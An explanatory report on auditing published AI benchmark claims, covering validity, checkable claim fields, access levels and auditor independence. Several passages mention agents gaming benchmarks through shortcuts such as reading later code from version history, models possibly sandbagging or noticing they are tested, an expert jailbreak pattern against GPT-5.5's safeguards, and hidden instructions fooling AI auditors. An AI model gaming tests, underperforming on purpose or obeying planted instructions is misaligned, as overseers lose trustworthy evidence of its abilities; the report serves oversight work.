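# Third-party auditing of AI evaluation claims, and calibrating reported scores through field studies

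## What an evaluation score claims and how outsiders can check it

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs according to a rule. AI developers publish the results when they release a model, mostly as percentages on named tests, and buyers, investors and regulators rely on those percentages when they choose, fund or restrict a system. An evaluation claim is a published statement that a named AI system reached a given result on a given test. In third-party auditing, someone other than the developer checks the claim.

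Readers can currently check few evaluation claims against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. That party can be an independent leaderboard, so the figure does not measure self-reporting. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These disagreements are hard to interpret because 96.5% of all results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

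### From a set of tasks to a percentage

Early tests of language models asked a model a question and compared its reply with an answer key. Many current tests evaluate agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little human help, and scoring them is a longer process.

In a software evaluation, a task might consist of a code repository, a description of a bug in it and an instruction to fix the bug. The model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. The harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens (small units of text), time, money or attempts. An automated grader, which is a program or another model, then decides whether the task counts as solved, usually by running tests when the task involves code. SWE-bench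 Verified, for example, is a benchmark built from bug reports on popular Python projects. A solution must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before, according to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The score is the number of solved tasks divided by the total.

An evaluation produces a percentage, but it also leaves behind artefacts that someone can inspect, such as tasks, prompts, settings, code, answers and grades. The most informative artefact is often the log, the step-by-step record of what the system received, did and submitted, and of how the grader judged it.

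The score therefore describes a whole configuration, meaning the model version, reasoning setting, harness, tools, budget and safeguards. As Anthropic notes, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and model together. Developers sometimes set up a configuration specially for an evaluation, for example with a larger budget or fewer safeguards than customers get. Such a staged configuration can be legitimate, provided the developer discloses it.

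In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model solves 70% of 400 software tasks. The automated grader passed 280 of the 400 submissions.

### From the score to capability, and from capability to use

From a score of 70% on those 400 tasks, most readers infer that the model is good at fixing bugs, and then that it will fix bugs in their own code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two inferences that can fail independently. The first requires internal validity, which means that high-scoring agents really have the skill and low-scoring agents really lack it. The second requires external validity, which means that the skill carries over to the setting where people intend to use it. The paper adds a third inference, from capability to safe deployment, because an agent can reach a correct result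 through a harmful action. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses an older term from psychological testing, predictive criterion validity, for whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

A score that lacks internal validity can be too high or too low. It is too high when the agent takes a shortcut, earning the score without doing what the task was meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents on SWE-Bench that looked into the repository's version history and found a later state of the code. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which even agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A score is too low when the harness lacks a tool the task requires, the grader rejects good answers, or the model refuses a task it could have done.

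CORE-Bench, for example, which researchers at Princeton University run on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper. The agent must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the Princeton team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the team's standard harness and reported 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and got 78%. He also found that the grader was marking correct answers wrong. The team had run each paper's code three times to set a tolerance for small variations, but where all three runs agreed exactly, the tolerance was zero and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team regraded the affected answers by hand, dropped one task whose dataset was no longer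 online, and arrived at 95%. The team describes this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, and its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the result as 77.78%, or 95.5% with manual validation.

The 42% was therefore counted correctly, but it was a poor measure of what the model could do. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher in the Princeton harness (51%) than in Claude Code (42%), so the choice of harness determined which of the two models looked stronger.

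Even after correction, the score did not establish how well the agent would perform in real use. The Princeton team had included only repositories that ran in less than 45 minutes, and it asked for selected results from each paper rather than all of them. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team concedes that both choices might make the benchmark easier than real reproduction. A scientist who asks an agent to reproduce a whole paper may therefore see a success rate much lower than 95%, even though the benchmark score is correct.

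There is evidence that this second inference fails for software. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, which found that maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench. Many of the maintainers' objections were about readability, code quality and project conventions, which the tests do not cover. A score can also understate how well a model did. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the simulated customer a better deal than the expected answer would have.

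Whether a flaw affects internal or external validity depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget that stops an agent early in a cybersecurity test. If the benchmark is supposed to measure the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the budget damages internal validity. If the claim covers only this model, in this harness, on this budget, the problem is one of external validity instead. Similarly, the harness effect in CORE-Bench is an error in a claim about Opus 4.5 but not in a claim about Opus 4.5 inside the Princeton harness, while the grading mistakes are errors in both.

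Caban suggests that losses compound across the stages of an evaluation. If 70% of the valid signal survives the writing of the tasks, 80% the simulation of users and 75% the grading, then at most 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not estimate the grading term for any of the benchmarks examined. The product is a useful warning that three modest flaws can combine into a large one, but it cannot be used to correct a score because it does not show whether the score is too high or too low. Shortcuts push a score up and faulty graders can push it down, so a benchmark with both problems might report nearly the right figure by luck.

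### What an audit settles and what a field study settles

An auditor wants to know whether the developer produced a score as reported, and whether the score measures what the developer says it measures. Auditing mostly addresses the first question, and a field study addresses the second. In a field study, researchers observe an AI system in real work, or show its output to the people who would have to accept it, and record a field outcome. A field outcome is the real result that the score is supposed to predict, such as a merged code change or a correct diagnosis. With enough field outcomes, researchers can attempt calibration, which means estimating what a given score corresponds to in practice, and with what uncertainty.

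An audit cannot replace a field study. Even if an auditor confirms all 280 passes in the invented example, a software company still does not know how many of those fixes its engineers would accept.

A field study does not remove the need for an audit, even for a buyer who cares only about results in real work. Suppose engineers review the 280 passing fixes behind the developer's 70% score and accept only 140. The model may have repaired all 280 bugs but left half of the repairs too untidy to merge, in which case the benchmark omits something that engineers care about. Or it may have earned 140 of the passes through shortcuts while the engineers accepted every genuine repair, in which case the score itself is wrong. The field result is the same in both cases. The difference matters most when the developer reports a score of 80% for its next model and there is no field study. Halving the new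 score makes sense only if the developer produced it in the same way as the old one and shortcuts are no more or less common than before, which an audit would have to check.

### Four checks that people call an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment can involve either or both. Checking whether the grader passed 280 of 400 submissions is verification. Measuring how well the model repairs software is evaluation, and an outsider could do it without seeing the developer's figure. The paper proposes audits that do both for a company's safety and security practices as a whole, with graded levels of assurance. These audits also rely on non-public information,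 because published material seldom gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the developers that belong to the Forum and sorts outside work by function. Confirmation examines how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Robustness work tests the developer's claims by different methods. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum was addressing claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and expressly excluded general performance evaluations, but these categories fit an ordinary benchmark score well enough.

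These functions include four activities that produce different evidence, so a reader who learns that a score "was audited" should find out which ones took place.

The lightest check is a review of the developer's method. The reviewer reads the task specifications, scoring rules and statistics and judges whether the test can support the claim. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of asking whether hacking exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. A reviewer can spot a badly chosen test before anyone has spent money on running it, but cannot see a mistake that occurs only when the test runs. For example, the written plan for CORE-Bench, with three runs per paper and a statistical tolerance, looks sensible, but reading it would not reveal such a mistake.

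Re-scoring means grading the existing answers again without rerunning the model. The Forum does not list it separately, though it is a form of confirmation. It requires the answers, the grading rules and preferably the logs, which is far less than a full repeat requires. Re-scoring raised the CORE-Bench result from 78% to 95%. However, the auditor has to accept the answers as given. If the developer ran the 400 tasks three times and handed over only the best run, re-scoring it will not reveal the other two.

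To re-run an evaluation, the auditor puts the model through the tasks again and compares the new result with the reported one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing, and says that assessors repeat selected results more often than whole suites, choosing those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Assessors need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the prompts, and the Forum admits that both are often hard to get. Models also vary from run to run, so a repeat that yielded 276 passes would not by itself discredit the reported 280. On Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, a tick marks each result that the team has reproduced. A successful repeat is good evidence that the number was not an accident or a fabrication, but it provides no evidence that the number is meaningful, since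 a faithful repeat also copies the original's flaws. The same model in the same harness, under the same faulty grader, would presumably have scored near 42% again.

Finally, outsiders can test the model by a method of their own, with tasks and graders that the developer did not choose. This is the Forum's robustness function, and the Forum names METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, as organisations that work this way. Such a test can expose a weakness that every faithful repeat of the original evaluation would miss. If an outside group finds that the model solves 50% of a different set of software tasks, the developer's 70% may still be accurate, because the new tasks may be harder. The new result is evidence about the capability that readers inferred from the score, but checking whether the grader passed 280 of the original 400 tasks requires going back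 to those tasks.

Supplementation is not designed to check anything. When a developer hires a biologist to write test questions, the evaluation improves, and the developer can truthfully say that outside experts took part. But this does not mean that anyone outside the company has examined the score.

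## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

An auditor who re-scores or re-runs an evaluation has to compare the result with the developer's published claim, which is often too vague for this. Suppose the developer in the invented example wrote, "Our model solves 70% of real-world software tasks," and an auditor repeated the test and got 61%. The developer could answer that it allowed three attempts per task, used a bigger budget, or left out 30 tasks with broken environments, and its sentence is compatible with all of these. An audit therefore begins by restating the sentence as a claim that a result could disprove.

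### How many published claims outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric, using only the information the creators had released with each claim. Just 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

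Chaudhury did not test whether the claims were true, so the other 79% may include many accurate ones. With only 61 claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%, even if they were drawn at random from all such claims. The obstacles are more informative than the percentage, because two of them take little effort to remove. A developer can reword a sentence, and it can usually publish settings it already has on file. Only the third requires it to hand over material.

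A larger study at the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, used a more lenient standard. Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model) and from reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Of all the claims, Mahule judged 38.1% well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety. The two studies do not conflict, because a document can support a claim well without giving an outsider enough information to repeat the test.

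In Reuel and colleagues' corpus, no agent result came with an evaluation plan or a statement of the limits on the run. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the third parties' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' included none. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the corpus does not draw on, but a reader starting from the published score would still have to search for them.

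### The fields of a checkable claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the problem to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. To answer them for a benchmark score, an auditor needs to fill in nine fields: the system, the task set and its version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the grading rule, the exclusions, the uncertainty, and the conclusion the score is meant to support.

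The entry for the system should give the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the active safeguards. A missing version can be reason enough to withdraw a claim. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) withdrew a ranking of five models partly because no record survived of which versions the providers had served.

Benchmark names are just as ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a result that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported for one part of a version called MATH-500. Developers also alter tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic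 test, and it disclosed the change. Without that disclosure, a reader might have compared the result with scores from the easier original.

A claim should state the harness and budget because the same model can score very differently when they change, as CORE-Bench showed. Yet even the people who build agent benchmarks seldom specify them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve such papers on a five-field disclosure schema. They averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for classical benchmarks. These averages are rough because the study was a pilot with a provisional schema. None of the twelve papers gave the cost of a run, and none fully specified its harness. The usual reason was that the paper identified its software environment by a repository tag, which the maintainers can later move to different contents, so an auditor could download and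 test the wrong environment. An identifier computed from the contents would avoid this problem.

The number of attempts can affect the score even more than the budget. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 50% with one attempt per task, but about 97% if the developer counted a task as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeded.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) states its grading rule and exclusions explicitly. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, tested six models on questions about a folder of financial documents. The paper specifies that the grader looked for the expected answer within the reply and did not require an exact match, that two of the 41 questions later proved defective, and how many runs counted towards each score. The run counts matter when comparing the models. With only the relevant documents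 in the folder, OpenAI's and Meta's models both scored 82.9%, but OpenAI's score is based on 123 runs and Meta's on 117. If the six missing runs had counted as failures, Meta's score would have been 78.9%.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. For the invented score of 280 out of 400, it runs from about 65% to 74%. The interval estimates how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, which is what most readers want to know, but it is too wide to use as the allowance for error in an audit. An auditor who re-scores the same 400 answers with the same deterministic grader should get exactly 280, so the developer cannot excuse a result of 270 by saying that it falls within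 the interval.

The last field, the conclusion, sets the standard for all the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define what they are measuring, and what that definition leaves out, before they run the test, which limits what they can claim afterwards.

When the published record leaves fields empty, the auditor has to ask the developer to fill them in, and the developer can use the answers to narrow the claim to one that will pass. For example, a developer whose website says its model "solves 70% of real-world software tasks" may tell the auditor that the claim covers 400 Python bugs attempted on a generous budget. If the auditor confirms the narrower claim, the broad one may stay on the website with the auditor's name beside it. To prevent this, the auditor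 can print the original sentence next to the rewritten claim, mark which fields the developer filled in later, and say that the verdict applies only to the rewritten claim.

### Capability, comparison and safeguards

The right entries for harness and budget depend on the kind of claim the developer is making. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. The first involves elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best possible performance.

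| Claim | Setup it needs | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete tasks of this type | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation methods, budget and cost, and why the setup is a credible stand-in for the claimed capability |
| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
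| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a given kind of attack | The strongest credible attack that the assumed adversary could mount | Safeguard configuration, attack strategy, harness, and the effort allowed to the attacker |

Evidence for a capability claim does not support a comparison between models. For example, comparing Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1's score in the Princeton harness would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. OpenAI would allow publication of such a pair of results if the label makes clear that each system had its own optimised setup.

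The reverse inference also fails. The Princeton team's standard harness was suitable for a comparison, but it badly understated what Opus 4.5 could do. A genuine success shows that a model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right setup. OpenAI therefore recommends calling a result a lower bound if the score is still rising when the budget runs out.

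A claim about safeguards needs to specify the kind of attacker it covers. If a model scores poorly on dangerous tasks with its safeguards on, it may lack the ability or it may be refusing, and a test with plain requests cannot show how it would respond to someone more determined. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom harness to carry the pattern from one turn to the next. A developer that had tried only simple prompts could have correctly reported a high refusal rate, but that rate would have supported a much narrower claim than robustness to expert misuse.

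OpenAI has an interest in these rules, since outside evaluators apply them to its models. It proposes its own coding tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents. A harness built by one of the competitors may not be neutral, so a fixed set of several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would be easier to defend. The underlying distinction does not depend on OpenAI's authority, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also holds that graders should always be the same across models, while the case for identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

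The three types leave out claims about how well the system works in the form customers get, which is probably what buyers care about most. Testing such a claim requires the ordinary product with its ordinary limits, rather than the strongest possible setup or a shared research harness. The invented sentence about "real-world software tasks" sounds like this kind of claim. If the developer obtained its 70% with a staged configuration and ten times the normal budget, the auditor should treat it as a capability claim and say so.

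### What the reporting standards would let an auditor check

Several groups have proposed lists of what an evaluation report should contain. The lists overlap, but each would help with a different part of an audit.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with advice from 23 experts. A developer that followed it would disclose the exact model versions, the active safeguards, the number of test items and runs, and whether anyone had compared the automated grader with human graders. With those details and the underlying materials, an auditor could repeat much of the test. Under STREAM, developers should also state what results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions in advance, a disclosure that most lists omit. An auditor could then check the conclusion as well as the number. The summary checklist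 has no separate line for tokens or cost, which matters more for tests of agents than for written questions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation: who carried it out, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. This information would help an auditor judge whether the evaluators had been in a position to find problems, though it would not be enough to repeat the test. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but much lower for the topics a sceptical reader would ask about first: 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators.

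For a claim about an agent, OpenAI's list fits best. It includes turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost, as well as how evaluators looked for shortcuts and refusals and how the confirmed cases changed the score. *Evaluation Cards* arranges published results in a common format so that an auditor can see which fields are empty and find conflicting reports of the same measurement. None of its benchmark records linked to a preregistered plan, so an auditor could not tell from this corpus whether a developer had settled its conclusion before it saw the results.

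An auditor could usefully combine the technical fields from STREAM, the budget from OpenAI and the circumstances from *Audit Cards*. But even a complete form contains only the developer's own statements, and every one of them could be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself.

### The objection that disclosure spoils the test

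Test builders have good reasons to keep some material private. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. A dataset about weapons or cyberattacks could also help someone carry out an attack. ISED accepts both concerns and warns that a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that withholding a few questions does little good and that test builders would have to withhold a large proportion.

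But this objection applies to only a few of the nine fields. It covers the tasks themselves, the detailed grading criteria and, in safeguard tests, the attack methods. A developer can publish the model version, budget, number of attempts and exclusions without revealing any tasks.

For these, ISED proposes disclosure in layers. The public gets a description of how the builders created and validated the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls, and the developer receives the detailed findings it needs for repairs. McCaslin and colleagues also propose that an independent third party inspect the sensitive details and that the developer print that party's statement in its own report. Technology can reduce the number of people who see anything sensitive. Google DeepMind (August 2026) described double-blind evaluations, in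 which an outside evaluator's questions run against a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google.

Gated disclosure addresses the objection to auditing, but readers without access can no longer judge a doubtful task for themselves. They depend on the people who were given access and on the terms that the developer or test builder set for it.

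### The invented claim in checkable form

With the fields filled in, the invented claim might look like this. All the details are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version of 1 June 2026, high reasoning setting, the same safeguards as customers get |
| Task set | Version 2.1, containing 400 bug reports from open-source Python projects |
| Harness | The developer's public coding tool, release 3.4, without internet access |
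| Budget | 2 million tokens and 60 minutes per task |
| Attempts | One per task, in a single run of the whole set |
| Grading rule | A task counts as solved if the failing tests pass and no test that passed before now fails |
| Exclusions | None; refusals and time-outs count as failures |
| Uncertainty | 280 of 400 solved (70%); 95% interval of 65% to 74% for similar tasks |
| Conclusion | With this tool and budget, the model fixes about 70% of such bugs to the standard of the tests. The developer makes no claim about whether engineers would accept the fixes. |

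This version is less impressive than "70% of real-world software tasks", but an auditor can now prove it wrong. A second attempt in the logs or 20 tasks missing from the total would each contradict a different line of it.

### Fixing the margin and the verdicts in advance

Few audits will reproduce every detail, so the auditor needs to decide how large an error must be to matter. Financial auditors call an error material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts, and the same test works here. Suppose that buyers of the invented model would look elsewhere if it solved fewer than 65% of the tasks, or 260. The developer could have overcounted by 20 without affecting the buyers' choice. But if the developer also claims to beat a rival that solved 272 of the same tasks, an overcount of only eight would erase the lead. The acceptable error can therefore differ for each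 conclusion that the developer draws from the same score.

A single margin for all tests works badly. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their 5% threshold for disagreement ignores sampling variation. A gap of five percentage points is one task on a 20-task test and 500 tasks on a 10,000-task test.

The auditor also has to set the margin before seeing the result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. For each claim, it looked for a margin that someone could have written down before the test. Without one, a developer can call any gap negligible after seeing it. Auditors face the same temptation, particularly when a client is waiting. The paper guarded against it by finalizing its protocol before calculating whether any evaluation had been large enough to support its claim.

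Four verdicts will cover most claims. "Confirmed" means the evidence supports the rewritten claim and any error is within the margin. "Confirmed with qualifications" means the number holds under a condition the developer had not disclosed, or holds with one discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of machine-learning papers, has a similar grade for results that fall just outside the target, or that hit it despite an unexplained departure from the procedure.

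"Not confirmed" means that the auditor carried out the check and the claim did not pass. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* notes that a claim can be correct even if the evaluation behind it was too small to support it, so the auditor should say whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is merely too weak. "Not checkable" means that the claim is too vague or the necessary artefacts are missing. This verdict could encourage secrecy, because a developer that expects a bad result would prefer "not checkable" to "not confirmed". The auditor can reduce this incentive by listing what it asked the developer for and what the developer refused to provide.

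Even fixed definitions can be unclear. *RECLAIM* froze its grading rubric and later found that different parts of it gave different scores to a claim with no checkable target. It published the rubric with this flaw uncorrected. Trying the verdicts on a few invented cases before the audit starts might catch such conflicts.

Each conclusion should get its own verdict, together with the evidence that decided it, as in the radiology audit. Suppose re-scoring the 400 invented answers yields 270 passes instead of 280. The overcount of ten is within the buyers' margin of 20, so the auditor confirms the main claim and prints the corrected figure of 67.5%. But the auditor does not confirm the claim to have beaten the rival's 272 passes.

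## Access, independence and the right to publish

An auditor can check a well-worded claim only if it can see the right material. The developer decides how much of this to hand over, and often has a say in who the auditor is and what the auditor publishes.

### What each level of access can settle

An auditor with access only to the public interface uses the same product as any customer, and can re-run a public benchmark or try the model on new tasks without the developer's cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies had no part. But if an auditor of the invented claim gets 240 passes where the developer reported 280, the auditor cannot tell from outside whether the developer overcounted, the model has changed since the test, or the developer's safeguards blocked some of the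 tasks.

Some developers give auditors more access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire. Comparing the two versions helps an auditor distinguish tasks the model cannot do from tasks it refuses. The chain of thought may show that the model planned a shortcut or noticed that it was in a test. This is good evidence about capability, but it all comes from the auditor's own runs, so it does not show how the developer arrived at 280.

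To check a reported score, an auditor needs logs and internal documents. It can then re-score the original answers, count the attempts and look for tasks missing from the total. However, the developer usually chooses which records to provide and could have edited them. Even a complete log of one run does not prove that there were no other runs. Cryptographic records can partly solve this problem.

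The deepest access is to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or to the developer's premises and systems. An auditor who can examine the model's internal activity can look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. One who can search the training data can check a developer's assurance that the model never saw the test tasks, which is hard to check any other way. Recounting 280 passes requires neither kind of access.

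### How much extra access is worth

Developers resist giving auditors deeper access because it can expose trade secrets, so auditors should know how much they would gain from it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this gain in three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it had to work with, and the network's size.

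In one audit, the network estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. When the network was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers had expected something like this, because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, which anyone who can query it can see.

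The results were very different when the network had to catch a cheating developer, one that answered a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the network stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input a further 0.05, but the layer between them added almost nothing.

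The third audit tested how well the network detected lies told by four large language models. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The detectors did not generalise well. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

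A benchmark score, like the fairness gap, is an average over a model's outputs, so an auditor who has good reason to think the outputs are genuine would probably learn more from extra tasks and repeated runs than from the weights. If the auditor suspects that the developer swapped the answers, the cheating-developer result suggests that more outputs alone may not help. Both conclusions rest on analogy, because none of the three audits checked a benchmark score, and two of them used small classifiers that the researchers had built. "Compute" in the paper also means the size of the auditing network, so the paper can't be used to estimate the cost of re-running 400 long software tasks.

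### The four AI Assurance Levels

In a January 2026 proposal for auditing whole companies, Brundage and colleagues grade each audit by how much confidence its conclusions deserve. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each row of this table adds to the access listed in the rows above.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; an interface to several model versions, chains of thought, safety filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
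| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, samples of test logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
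| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

An audit's level rises as the auditor relies less on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says. AAL-2 requires the auditor to gather most of its evidence directly, for example by reproducing a sample of the company's evaluations and confirming that the model it examines is the one in use. At AAL-3, the auditor must be free to pursue any concern, and someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive it.

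Brundage and colleagues estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time, expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

If the developer in the invented example had hidden two worse runs, an AAL-1 audit would probably miss them, but an AAL-2 audit would have a fair chance of finding them. An auditor checking only one score could ask for the test logs and the freedom to repeat evaluations that AAL-2 provides, without also reviewing the company's governance. This should cost much less than a full AAL-2 audit.

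Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A developer would then have less reason to refuse access in the hope of a "not checkable" verdict.

### Independence as a grade

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose three separate grades, each from 0 to 3. Their protocol is for audits of AI agents, including those where the auditor is also an agent.

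Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. A system that reviews itself gets 0, an outside firm that the audited company hires and pays gets 2, and an auditor that a third party appoints and pays gets 3. Substrate independence concerns the components the auditor shares with the audited system, such as the underlying model, tools, safety filters and hosting. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. Logs under the provider's control get 1, because the provider could rewrite them. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because someone seeking an undeserved good result needs only one weak point.

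An AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits gets 0 for shared components, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. A malicious instruction hidden in a document may fool both, and a model used as a judge tends to score text higher if it would have written it. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Then 1% of faults escape both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% escape if their misses coincide completely, in which case the auditor has contributed nothing. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the miss rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

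Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. By the standard formula, n auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number are never equivalent to more than two. Using different vendors helps, but Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only roughly two independent votes. For the highest grade, they require either a group of models from different vendors or a fixed, rule-based check that anyone can repeat without the audited company's help.

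They also calculated what their model implies for a purchasing agent. An internal team using an AI auditor from the same family, with ordinary provider logs, would catch and report 5.9% of the missed faults in two of four classes and none in the other two. An outside firm with a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and tamper-evident records would catch and report at least 77.3% in every class. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, and the large gap between the two arrangements is more believable than either number. The 5.9% assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Varying those two assumptions gives a range of 2.0% to 15.7%, and a less generous assumption about the rule-based checker lowers the 77.3% to 45.8%.

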